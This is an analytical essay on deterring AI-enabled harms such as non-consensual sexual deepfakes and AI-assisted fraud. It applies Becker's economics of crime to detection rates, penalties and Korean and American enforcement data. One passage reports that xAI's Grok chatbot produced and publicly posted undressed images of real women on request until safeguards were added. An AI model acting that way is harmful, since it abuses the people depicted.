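# Deterring AI-enabled harms when production is cheap and detection is rare

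## Which harms are meant and why offenders are seldom caught

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech and video on request. Some people use them to make sexual pictures of a colleague or classmate, to make sexual images of children, or to trick strangers out of their savings. Many legislatures have made these acts crimes, relying mainly on deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a sanction such as a fine or a prison term. Deterrence differs from making the act impossible, as a developer tries to do by building a model that refuses the request, and from locking up an offender so that he cannot repeat it.

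How well such a threat deters depends on the severity of the sanction and on its certainty, which is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction. A legislature can raise severity by passing a law, as the United States Congress did in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which covers knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) gives the maximum prison terms as two years for images of an adult and three for images of a minor. Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, also observes that there is little enforcement despite an abundance of such laws. Legislatures cannot raise certainty directly by passing a law, and it is low for most of the harms described here.

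### The harms in scope

These harms all involve a great many acts, most of them cheap to commit and each with one or a few victims. Rare, catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon, is different because punishment afterward comes too late.

Synthetic intimate imagery means AI-made sexual or nude images or video of a real person who did not consent. Louk cites estimates that 96 to 99 percent of it shows women. In a 2024 survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, one in eight people aged 13 to 20 said they personally knew a victim. In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, 15 percent of American high school students said they had heard of such an image of someone at their school during the 2023–24 school year. These surveys measure awareness, not the number of images, and a single image shared around a school of a thousand pupils can produce hundreds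 of yes answers.

AI-made child sexual abuse material overlaps with non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Offenders can make it from a clothed photograph of a real child, and a pupil who makes a fake nude of a fourteen-year-old classmate produces both kinds of material at once. Other images show children who do not exist, and American federal law covers some of those too.

Fraud with generated text, voices or faces is easier to count, because victims lose money and many report it. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related losses. In these scams, offenders use chat generators to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently, and circulate fake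 videos in which a celebrity or chief executive recommends the scheme. Businesses lost over $30 million to AI-assisted messages that impersonated their own managers or partners. Calls in which a cloned voice imitated a relative in distress cost victims over $5 million.

The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so these figures cannot show a trend. They also depend on what victims noticed. Losses to investment scams of all kinds exceeded $8 billion in 2025, and the FBI takes the gap between that sum and the $632 million as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. This is plausible, but the gap alone does not prove it, because investment fraud was already common before chat generators existed. Some complainants may also blame AI wrongly.

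### What production costs

A nudification tool is a site, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into synthetic intimate imagery. The best recent survey of the market is *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British charity. In March 2026 its researchers found 181 websites that turn an uploaded picture of a real person into a sexualised image or video. Most give away a few images, usually one to five, and then sell credits at $0.10 to $0.50 per output or subscriptions at roughly $10 to $20 a month. The researchers elsewhere put the cheapest pictures at about $1, but the difference is too small to matter much to someone deciding whether to make one.

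The 181 sites together drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest drew over 9 million. These figures do not measure offences, because some people leave without uploading anything, some upload pictures of themselves, and the same person may be counted at several sites. The total also omits bots inside messaging apps and any site that an ordinary search does not turn up. If, purely for illustration, one visitor in a hundred made a single image of someone else, the result would be about 400,000 images a month, far more than any police force could investigate. An earlier count by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found 24 million visitors in September 2023 across 34 providers. The newer list is five times as long, so comparing the two totals does not give a reliable growth rate.

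AI in general is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, falls 13-fold a year. In their example, the lowest cost of scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

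Epoch AI's tests cover mathematics, science and games, so its rate is only a loose guide to prices for image tools. It applies more directly to fraud, where scammers use models to hold conversations. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an exchange that costs a scammer a dollar in model use today would cost about eight cents next year. At the slower rates, it would cost ten to twenty cents. Generating still images is already so cheap that a further fall in price will probably change little. Buyers are more likely to get longer and more convincing video for the same money, and some nudification services already offer full-length films.

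### One image through the supply chain

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself at a wedding, and a male coworker wants a nude version of it. He needs no technical skill, because several other parties have already done the technical work.

A developer first trains a general-purpose image model on a vast collection of pictures from the web. How the developer releases the model determines what it can do about misuse later. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can log requests, refuse them and ban users. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training, and run the model without the developer seeing how it is used. Nudification tools are typically built on open-weight image models, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

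Hosted models can cause harm when the provider's safeguards are poor. In December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public replies. One researcher counted about 6,700 images an hour over a 24-hour period. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the function on X to paying users, but people could still reach the same model in other ways. On 14 January, it added safeguards against edits that undress people. The institute's researchers still found over 33,000 requests in February and over 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. xAI could intervene at any time because every request passed through its computers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

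In the wedding example, a hobbyist takes an open-weight model, trains it further on sexual images and uploads the result to a model-sharing site. Such sites also host variants that each reproduce a specific person's face or body. Louk reports over 34,000 of these on a single site, with more than 15 million downloads in total.

The next party is the tool operator, the business that puts a model behind a web page with an upload button. The operator rents storage and delivery from a hosting company and an address from a domain registrar. A handful of hosting companies serve most of the sites. For the ten busiest sites, about half of visits come from people who go straight to the address and a quarter from unpaid search results. App stores have also carried such tools. Operators advertise too. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026) describes a network of about 45,000 accounts on X,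 very likely automated, that posted more than 74,000 times in eleven months to promote one service.

The man pays through a payment provider, by card, cryptocurrency or the in-app currency of a messaging service. The sums are small even in total. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an estimate of just over $36 million for the whole nudification business. The man has his picture within minutes, and he may post it on a social network or send it to friends.

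Ding and colleagues divide the technologies behind such an image into eleven categories, from training data to payment processors. Apart from the user and the tool operator, most of the companies involved are intermediaries, meaning third parties whose services the offence depends on. They are often mainstream firms, and the institute found no evidence that the hosting and payment companies knew what they were supporting.

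### Where cases are lost

Certainty is the product of four probabilities: that someone reports the offence, that investigators identify the offender, that prosecutors bring charges, and that a court convicts. If each were one half, one offence in sixteen would end in a conviction. If any one of them is close to zero, so is the product, however high the others are.

If the man keeps the wedding picture on his phone and never shares it, the woman does not know it exists and cannot report it. He may still have committed a crime, since recent British legislation covers making such images as well as sharing them. The tool's operator may have a record of the upload, but it has no commercial reason to hand it over.

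If an offender sends a picture to a private group, the victim may learn of it months later or never. Researchers at the institute could observe very little of what happens in encrypted chats and closed groups. Police can see little more unless they have an informant or a seized phone.

Public posting gives the victim something to report, but attribution, linking the image to the person who made it, is still difficult. Louk describes users who rely on throwaway accounts and virtual private networks, which hide the network address that would otherwise lead back to them. Other people also copy the image within minutes, and the first upload gets lost among the reposts. AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew over 45 million views in seventeen hours before they were removed. Few victims' images are copied that much, so for an ordinary victim the anonymous account is a bigger obstacle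 than the reposts.

Investigators could ask the tool operator for its customer records if they could find the operator, but privacy services conceal the owner's name in the domain register for 144 of the 181 sites. The institute identified 14 companies behind the sites, with registrations as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered solely in one country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest had registrations in both England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law.

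A user who runs an open-weight model at home removes even that lead, because there is no operator, payment or outside log, and the evidence sits on his own disk. He can use a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on one a year or less behind the leading models, judged mostly by tests of language ability.

Cases also fail when the victim can identify the offender. In October 2023 a teenager in New Jersey discovered that a classmate had used a nudification site on her Instagram photographs and shared the resulting images on Snapchat. She knew who he was, which Louk calls exceptional, but prosecutors brought no charges. They could not use the information that school officials had gathered, and the boy and the witnesses refused to talk to police or give them access to their devices. She sued him in February 2024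 for $150,000 per image. In October 2025 she sued the site's alleged operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands that, according to her complaint, is run by people in Belarus.

Her case suggests when offenders are more likely to be caught. Many know their victims; the institute's researchers found posts asking for images of girlfriends, former partners, sisters and cousins. Some offenders want the woman to find out, because they mean to humiliate her. She then becomes a witness, and if the source photograph went only to twenty friends, the list of suspects is short. The chance of being caught therefore varies a good deal within this one offence, and is probably highest for an acquaintance who posts images to hurt the victim and close to nil for a stranger who keeps them to himself.

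Fraud victims usually discover the loss and have a reason to report it, but the offender is often in another country and hard to arrest. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. This type of fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, including scams that did not use AI. The threat of prison in the United States does little to deter organisers while they stay out of reach, and even less to deter trafficked people who send the messages under duress.

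## Estimating the threat an offender faces

The organisers of scam compounds can ignore American law while no American court can reach them. A man who makes a fake nude of a coworker usually lives within reach of the same police as she does, so the size of the threat he faces is worth estimating. The usual method comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and money.

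### When an offence pays

Becker writes the expected value of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). Here p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. For a prison term, f means lost earnings plus whatever the offender would pay to keep his freedom. Y is what he gets out of the offence, in cash or in satisfaction, and U converts money into utility, economists' measure of how well off someone is. Some people are indifferent to risk as such, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 bothers them exactly as much as losing $10 for certain. For them the expression reduces to Y − pf. If Y is the gain minus the cost of production, and doing nothing is worth zero, such a person offends when

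gain − production cost > probability × sanction.

The right-hand side is the expected sanction.

In a hypothetical example, a man values a fake nude of a colleague at $20. A conviction would cost him the equivalent of $10,000, and one offence in a thousand ends in conviction, so the expected sanction is $10. If the picture costs $50 to make, he does not make it. If a nudification tool charges $0.50, he makes it because he is still $9.50 ahead after subtracting the expected sanction.

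At a price of $50, the law played no part in his decision, because he would have lost $30 on the picture even with no police. The threat of conviction changes what he does only when the price is between $10 and $20. A legislature that passed its law when fakes were expensive, and then saw few of them, could easily have credited the law with an effect that came from the price.

If the tool costs $0.50, the probability of conviction would have to rise to 0.195 percent, or about one in 513, to deter the offender. If the tool were free, the probability would have to rise to 0.2 percent, so further price cuts barely change how likely the police must make conviction.

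*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes a population in which people would gain different amounts from an act, and everyone whose gain exceeds the threat commits it. In the example, the fall in price moves the dividing line from $60 to $10.50, so everyone whose gain lies between those figures becomes an offender. Their number would be hard to estimate because the reward for making an intimate fake is mostly not money.

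The condition depends on the probability and sanction that the offender believes he faces. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects in deepfake cases had not realised they were committing a serious offence, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). A boy who thinks he is sharing a joke expects a sanction of about zero, so no probability of conviction would deter him.

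An estimate that counts only convictions can also understate the threat. Becker notes that it could include the burden of arrests, detentions and trials that end without a conviction. For a teenager, a police search of his phone or a call to his parents may be worse than anything a juvenile court would order.

### How volume lowers certainty

In Becker's model, p is the probability of conviction, or the number of offences that end in conviction divided by the total number of offences. If police and courts can handle only so many cases, p falls as offences rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can secure 500 convictions a year. With 5,000 offences a year, the probability of conviction is 10 percent. With 500,000 offences, it is 0.1 percent. For a sanction worth $10,000, the expected sanction drops from $1,000 to $10, even though the law and the police budget have not changed. Keeping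 the probability at 10 percent would take 50,000 convictions a year.

Cheaper production brings in more offenders. Because the number of convictions stays at 500, the extra offences lower the risk of conviction for each one, which makes offending worthwhile for some people whom the earlier risk deterred. Their offences then lower the risk further.

Spreading a fixed amount of enforcement over more offenders can also produce two stable levels of crime. Suppose that 5,000 sellers of images would each gain $1,500 from an offence after costs, that 495,000 casual users would each gain $19.50, and that nobody offends more than once a year. If only the sellers offend, the expected sanction is $1,000, which is low enough for the sellers to continue but high enough to deter the casual users. If everyone offends, the expected sanction falls to $10, and everyone has a reason to continue. Either situation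 could therefore persist with the same people, law and police.

The tipping point is about 256,000 offences a year, where 500 convictions give each offence a 0.195 percent chance of conviction. Below it, casual users drop out, which raises the risk for those who remain, so more of them drop out. Above it, offences climb toward 500,000 a year. A craze that spread through schools for a single term could push offences past the tipping point, and they would stay high after it ended. Police could bring them back down from 500,000 with slightly more than 975 convictions a year, about twice their normal capacity. Once the casual users had stopped, 500 convictions a year would be enough again.

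This favors a short, intense enforcement effort over a long, thin one, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold. If the gains from crime are distributed differently, there may be only one stable crime level, and the extra convictions would have to continue to keep crime below it. Offenders also need to notice that the risk has changed, which may take years. The argument also assumes that enforcement capacity is fixed, but it can grow. South Korean police caught 3,557 suspects for online sex crimes in the year to October 2025, up 48 percent from 2,406 the year before, The Korea Herald reports. They had launched a crackdown after the discovery in August 2024 of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew.

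### The risk per item and the risk per producer

Many offenders make more than one item, and each additional item raises their chance of being caught. If each item independently has a probability p of leading police to its maker, the chance that at least one of n items does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1 percent, someone who makes 100 items has a 9.5 percent chance of being caught, and someone who makes 1,000 has a 63 percent chance.

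Heavy producers face a greater threat, but it does not necessarily deter them better, because their gains grow too. The man who gains $19.50 per picture faces one $10,000 sanction if caught, however many pictures he has made. A thousand pictures bring him $19,500, while the expected sanction is about $6,300. His expected sanction per picture has therefore fallen from $10 for a single picture to about $6.30. One more picture adds less than 0.04 percentage points to his risk of being caught, because police would probably have caught him over an earlier one anyway. A court can prevent this fall by making the sentence depend on the number of items, provided that investigators find them all.

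A recent Korean case shows how much the two counts can differ. Jung's *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that police arrested a Seoul traffic officer in September 2026. The search warrant cited three deepfake images. Investigators found about 5,600 illicit files on his devices, including some 2,600 deepfakes, and they allege that he had made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew since March 2022. Prosecutors then sent him to trial in custody, according to 이데일리's *공소청, 성착취물 제작·유포한 현직 경찰 구속기소…임용 뒤에도 범행 지속* (2026).

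At the invented detection rate of 0.1 percent per item, 400 items would have meant a 33 percent chance of being caught. But he is accused of distributing only dozens of images, and the ones he kept to himself carried almost no risk until someone examined his phone. For 40 shared images, the formula gives about 4 percent. An estimate of an offender's risk should therefore count only the items that other people can see, not everything he makes. In this case, an undercover investigator who had followed a Telegram chat room for several months exposed him.

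The formula also assumes that detections are independent, but they often are not, because a producer generally uses the same method to hide every item. Suppose that nine producers in ten leave no trace, while the tenth is careless and runs a 1 percent risk with each item. The average risk is still 0.1 percent per item, but the chance of catching a randomly chosen producer of 1,000 items is 10 percent instead of 63, because the careful nine are never caught, however much they make. Differences in skill always lower the figure, so the independent calculation is best read as an upper limit when police cannot single out heavy producers.

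One arrest can expose all of a seller's customers. *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who advertised on social media that he would turn photographs of acquaintances into sexual deepfakes. He sold them from 2023 until February 2026, when police caught him and 112 men who had sent him pictures and bought the results. A man who bought one video from him ran much the same risk as the seller. If a seller's 1,000 videos give police a 63 percent chance of finding him, and he keeps records of his customers, each customer's risk is also close to 63 percent, even though each bought only one video.

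The per-item calculation hardly matters for the operator of a large nudification site. If a site produced 400,000 images a month and investigators traced one in a thousand back to it, they would have 400 leads a month. They would still need to identify the owner and find him in a country that will arrest him, and neither becomes much easier as the number of images grows. An operator's risk is therefore close to all or nothing, and it depends more on where he lives than on how many images he produces.

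Operators within reach of the police can face a much greater threat than users do. In the crackdown that 김 describes, Korean police caught 38 people suspected of running sites with illegal sexual content, AI-made or otherwise, and detained 16 of them, or 42 percent. They detained 4 percent of all 3,430 suspects.

### What police figures count

South Korea publishes unusually detailed figures on these offences. Its police count a case as cleared when they have caught a suspect. The table's figures come from The Korea Herald for the first year and from 김 for the second. Every row except the last covers all online sex crimes, including hidden-camera footage and child abuse material.

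| | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 – Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| Cleared cases | 3,411 (77%) | 3,267 (74%) |
| Suspects | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| Suspects detained | 221 | 148 |
| Recorded deepfake cases | 1,553 | 1,168 |

A clearance rate covers only cases that police recorded, so it can be about three in four even when police catch few offenders. If victims report one offence in fifty and police clear three quarters of the reports, police have caught the offender in 1.5 percent of offences.

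The rate for deepfakes alone may also be lower than the table suggests. In 2023 the arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48 percent, far below the rate for other digital sex offences, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). It has probably risen since. The Korea Herald reports that 895 teenagers made up 61.8 percent of deepfake suspects in the first year of the table, which implies about 1,450 suspects for 1,553 cases. These figures don't give a clearance rate, because a single case can have many suspects, as the one with 112 buyers did.

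Foreign platforms are one reason cases stall. The Korea Times reports that Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58 percent. The share of requests that identified someone must be lower, since a response may contain only a throwaway email address.

There is no count of all offences to compare with the police figures. The closest substitute is the caseload of the Korean media regulator, which reviews sexual deepfakes for removal or blocking. It had more than 17,000 such videos up for review by August 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). At their 2026 pace, police would have recorded about 940 deepfake cases over eight months and, at the overall clearance rate, cleared about 700 of them, or roughly four cases for every hundred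 videos up for review.

This comparison does not give a detection rate, because the units differ. One case may involve hundreds of videos, as the traffic officer's did, and several of the regulator's entries may be copies of the same video. Both problems make enforcement look weaker than it is. But the regulator sees only what someone has posted and someone else has noticed, so the comparison omits pictures that stay on a phone or in a closed chat.

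The two sources also show opposite trends. Police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences from January to October 2026, down from 1,603 in the same months of 2025. Both ten-month counts are larger than the twelve-month counts in the table, so police must have counted offences differently. 김 reports that police attribute the fall to heavier punishment and a government-wide response. Yet the regulator had more videos to review in eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

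A fall in recorded cases is weak evidence that a threat is deterring offenders unless a measure that does not depend on reports to the police also falls. If the police record fewer cases while a regulator finds more videos, there may be fewer offenders, each making more videos. It is also possible that more of the videos come from abroad, that the regulator has got better at finding them, or that victims have lost faith in the police and stopped reporting. Only the first explanation would mean that deterrence had succeeded, and then only partly.

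The same caution applies to the earlier and steeper drop during the first crackdown. Reports of deepfake sex crimes fell from 17.57 a day in the second week of September 2024 to 2.86 a day in late October, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Telegram chat rooms had come to light in August, and many women presumably then searched for their own pictures and reported offences that were months or years old. Some decline was bound to follow once they had reported them. But the rate has stayed low, at about four recorded offences a day in 2026, which is at least consistent with a change in behaviour.

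### When police know the offender

Identifying an offender does not guarantee a charge. In the New Jersey school case, the victim knew which classmate had made the pictures, but police could not get enough usable evidence. Moen (2024), in *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation*, reports that in January 2024, three months after the school district alerted the families, they learned there would be no charges. The offender faced no criminal sanction even though two of the four probabilities that make up certainty, those of report and identification, were effectively 100 percent.

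The girl, then 15, sued the boy under the name Jane Doe. In Doe v. K.G., she seeks $150,000 for each time the pictures were shared. TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) reports that her complaint also accuses the police and other institutions of failing to protect girls at the school. Within two weeks, a judge issued a temporary order that barred the boy from viewing or sharing the images and from deleting data on his phone or computer. The ban on deletion matters because the criminal case had failed partly for lack of access to devices.

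Polinsky and Shavell argue that private suits work well when victims already know who harmed them, as here, because the prospect of compensation gives victims a reason to sue. Public enforcement has the advantage when someone must first find the offender. The damages Doe claims would also remove the volume discount, since they rise with every disclosure. But a schoolboy is unlikely to have $150,000, and a family needs money, time and some courage to sue, so in most cases the threat of a suit adds little to the threat of prosecution.

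A student in Washington State admitted making fake nudes, and police told the prosecutor they had probable cause for a cyber harassment charge. The prosecutor declined to bring one, according to PetaPixel's *Police Report Reveals How Deepfake Nude Photos Took Over a High School* (2024). Police had learned of the images from three parents. The school had not told them, although its administrators were legally required to report sexual abuse.

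Other cases have gone further, leading to charges or probation. SAN's *How deepfake nudes of a Louisiana teen led to her expulsion* reports that detectives and school officers searched students' phones, found deepfake nudes of eight female students and two adults, and charged one boy. The school expelled one of the girls in the pictures, which is likely to discourage other victims from coming forward. Fortune (2024) reports that a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation in 2024 over fake nudes of girls at their high school.

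These cases reached the news because they were unusual, so they cannot provide a charging rate. The difference between Louisiana and New Jersey is that investigators in Louisiana got into the phones. The law has also changed since the two decisions not to charge. Louk counts at least 45 American states with specific provisions on intimate deepfakes, and since May 2025 federal prosecutors have been able to use the Take It Down Act, which also requires platforms to remove reported images. Prosecutors who lacked a suitable offence in early 2024 probably have one now, but the new laws do not help those who lacked evidence.

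An offender's age can rule out a criminal sanction. In 2024, The Korea Times reported that 78 (15.4 percent) of the suspects Korean police had caught for deepfake sex crimes by late October were aged 10 to 14 and exempt from criminal liability. Teenagers made up 59 percent of suspects in the most recent Korean figures. About half of the offenders who stood trial received suspended sentences, according to an analysis by the broadcaster MBC that NPR cites. An offender may reasonably see a suspended sentence as a much lighter sanction than the maximum term in the statute.

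### Putting the chain together

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a rough range for intimate fakes that someone other than the maker has seen. The identification figures in the table below are the Korean arrest rate for fake sexual material in 2023 and the clearance rate for all online sex crimes in 2025–26. The other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
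| Someone reports the offence | 2% | 20% |
| Police identify the offender | 48% | 74% |
| Prosecutors bring charges | 50% | 80% |
| A court convicts | 90% | 95% |
| All four | 0.4% | 11% |

The high estimate is about 26 times the low one. Reporting accounts for a factor of 10, and the other three steps together account for a factor of 2.6. Better police statistics would therefore do little to narrow the range, because they omit unreported offences.

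Improving the later steps can also raise the chance of conviction only so far. If police identified every offender in the low estimate, the chance would only double, to 0.9 percent. Raising reports from 2 to 10 percent would instead multiply it by five, as long as police and courts could handle five times as many cases. Otherwise, the extra reports would lengthen the queue without adding convictions.

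The weakest assumption in the table is the share of victims who go to the police, which a survey of victims could measure. Such a survey would miss images that never leave the maker's phone, because the people in them don't know the images exist. Only the makers could answer a survey about those images, and their chance of conviction is far below even the low estimate.

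## Deciding whether heavier penalties can offset rare detection

A legislature that cannot easily raise an offender's chance of conviction can still raise the penalty. In Becker's model, people who are indifferent to risk respond only to the expected penalty, so a penalty ten times as heavy exactly offsets a chance of conviction one tenth as large. If heavier penalties really can substitute for police work, rare detection is a much smaller problem than it seems.

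### The case for severity

Catching more offenders requires spending on police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. On these assumptions, the cheapest way to deter offenders is to combine a very small probability of catching them with a very large penalty. Becker concluded that society should lower the probability "arbitrarily close to zero" and raise the punishment to match. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm later described this as hanging offenders with probability zero. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) quote both remarks and set out the argument formally in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*.

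To keep deterrence constant as the probability of conviction p falls, the penalty must equal c/p, where c is a fixed sum. Polinsky and Shavell set c equal to the harm, so an offence that does $1,000 of harm and leads to conviction one time in ten carries a fine of $10,000. The offender then pays for the harm on average, and he offends only if he gains more than others lose. That makes sense for a factory whose emissions are a by-product of something useful, but few legislatures would want to permit an intimate fake whenever its maker's enjoyment exceeds the victim's suffering. To deter him altogether, c must be at least as large as his gain.

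Suppose a man pays $0.50 for a fake nude of a colleague that is worth $20 to him, so he gains $19.50 if he isn't punished. If one such offence in 1,000 leads to conviction, a sanction equivalent to $19,500 is enough to deter him. If he keeps the picture on his phone and his chance of conviction is one in 100,000, the sanction has to be equivalent to $1.95 million.

For fakes that other people have seen, the rough estimate of the chance of conviction was 0.4 to 11 percent. At those odds, a sanction worth between $177 and $4,875 would be enough to deter people, and a conviction for a sex offence already costs most people more than that. Under the model, heavier penalties are therefore unnecessary for many shared images, but penalties for hidden ones would have to be enormous.

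### What an offender has to lose

No court can collect $1.95 million from a student with $2,000 in the bank. He would lose the same $2,000 under any larger fine, and with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fined, his expected loss is $2. To impose a heavier penalty, the state has to use prison.

Suppose he would pay $50,000 to avoid each year in prison. The $19,500 sanction then corresponds to a term of under five months, and the $1.95 million sanction to 39 years. The Take It Down Act's two-year maximum for images of adults is equivalent to losing $100,000. If he expects a conviction to mean serving the full two years, the risk outweighs a gain of $19.50 as long as his chance of conviction is at least 1 in 5,128. Doubling the maximum to four years would move that threshold to 1 in 10,256. This would affect only people whose chance of conviction lies between the two figures, because those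 at greater risk already had enough reason to stop, and the man with a 1 in 100,000 chance would still expect to gain.

This calculation gives the fourth year in prison the same weight as the first, but many people care less about years further in the future. If the student gives each year five sixths of the weight of the one before, a ten-year term counts as about five years, and no term counts as more than six. Avoiding six years in prison is worth $300,000 to him, so even a life sentence would not deter him if his chance of conviction were below 1 in 15,385.

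Prison is also expensive, so once fines can't be raised any further, harsher penalties cost the state more. Dhami and al-Nowaihi call a fine ideal if it only moves money from the offender to the victim or the state, at a fixed administrative cost. With an ideal fine, halving the probability of punishment and doubling the penalty always saves money. With prison, it saves money only if the savings on police and trials exceed the cost of the longer terms. If people commit 100,000 offences despite the threat of prison, a 1 percent chance of a one-year term produces 1,000 prisoners who serve 1,000 years in total. A 0.1 percent chance of a ten-year term produces 100 prisoners who serve the same total, so the state saves on investigations but not on prison.

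If offenders dislike risk, a severe but unlikely penalty can deter them more than a smaller, likelier one with the same average loss. A standard way to model dislike of risk is to assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption, a man with $120,000 would find a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 as bad as losing about $10.40 for certain. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 has the same average loss of $10, but he would find it as bad as losing about $21.50 for certain. Becker recognised that offenders may instead enjoy risk, in which case the smaller, likelier penalty deters them more.

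Heavier penalties can also lower the probability of conviction. A wrongful conviction does more harm if the sentence is longer, and image offences leave room for mistakes because several people may have used the same phone, or someone else may have logged in to the account that posted the picture. A judge who knows that a guilty verdict means ten years will probably ask for stronger proof than one who is considering a fine. A girl may hesitate to report a classmate if a report would ruin his life. If doubling the penalty halved the share of offences that end in conviction, the expected sanction would not change. Dhami and al-Nowaihi list other obstacles from the literature, including a public that rejects such punishments as unfair and officials who collude with defendants to get them acquitted.

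### Giving offenders a reason to stop at the lesser offence

In 1970 the economist George Stigler pointed out that very severe penalties for minor offences leave no room to punish major ones more heavily. If a thief faces the same punishment for taking $5 as for taking $5,000, the punishment gives him no reason to take the smaller amount. Economists call the effect of the extra penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence.

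The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) describes four Korean teenagers who pressured victims into making real explicit recordings by falsely telling them that fake videos of them were already circulating. The teenagers produced 79 illegal recordings in ten months. If making a single fake for private use already carried the maximum sentence, someone who had made one would not risk a longer sentence by moving on to this kind of coercion.

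Equal maximum sentences can still give an offender a reason to avoid the worse act if that act is easier to detect. With a sanction equivalent to $1.95 million and a one in 100,000 chance of conviction, a man who keeps a picture to himself faces an expected sanction of $19.50. If posting it raises his chance of conviction to one in 1,000, the expected sanction rises to $1,950. He has no such reason to avoid later threatening the victim to keep her from going to the police, because a threat that works lowers his risk and one that fails can't add to a sentence already at the maximum.

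### Whether offenders would notice a heavier penalty

The Korea Times reports that many Korean deepfake suspects come under the juvenile justice system, so a longer maximum term for adults changes little for them. Some offenders also believe that a fake image hurts nobody, and 이데일리 reports a proposal, made at an event in Seoul in November 2026, to prevent reoffending by correcting that belief. Offenders who believe this have little reason to find out what the penalty is.

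Adults who know the law may still misjudge a tiny risk. Becker used expected utility theory, in which a one-in-a-thousand chance has exactly a thousandth of the weight of a certainty. Decades of experiments have contradicted this theory, so Dhami and al-Nowaihi tested Becker's argument for rare, severe punishment under two alternatives with better support. In rank-dependent utility, people weigh probabilities unevenly. Cumulative prospect theory adds that they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Dhami and al-Nowaihi find that the argument holds under both theories.

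One reason is that people in these theories typically give small probabilities too much weight. Dhami and al-Nowaihi emphasise a formula by the psychologist Drazen Prelec, which turns a probability p into a weight of exp(−β(−ln p)^α). With α = 0.65 and β = 1, a chance of one in a thousand gets a weight of about 3 percent, or 30 times the true probability. One of one in 100,000 gets about 0.75 percent, or 750 times the true probability. Someone who weighs risks this way would fear a rare, enormous penalty more than a likelier, moderate one with the same expected value.

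The result depends on people paying attention to the risk. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who devised prospect theory, observed that people either exaggerate very unlikely events or ignore them. Suppose a man treats any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. If his chance of being caught is one in 100,000, he ignores a $1.95 million penalty and would ignore a larger one too. If police raised his risk above one in 10,000, he would start to take the whole penalty into account. If some offenders exaggerate small risks and others ignore them, heavier penalties can deter only the first group, while a large enough rise in the chance of being caught can deter both.

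### Evidence from prisons and policing

*Deterrence*, by the criminologist Nagin, reviews what happened when governments changed penalties or policing. He gives little weight to studies that compare imprisonment rates with crime rates, because prison reduces crime by locking offenders up as well as by deterring others, and because crime rates also affect imprisonment rates. He finds five studies of the threat of prison convincing.

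California's third-strike law increased sentences that were already long. It threatened people who had two convictions for serious or violent felonies with 25 years or more for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others who had one such conviction and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offense. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison. Those facing a third strike had about 20 percent fewer arrests. This deterrent effect was small for such a large threat, and the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

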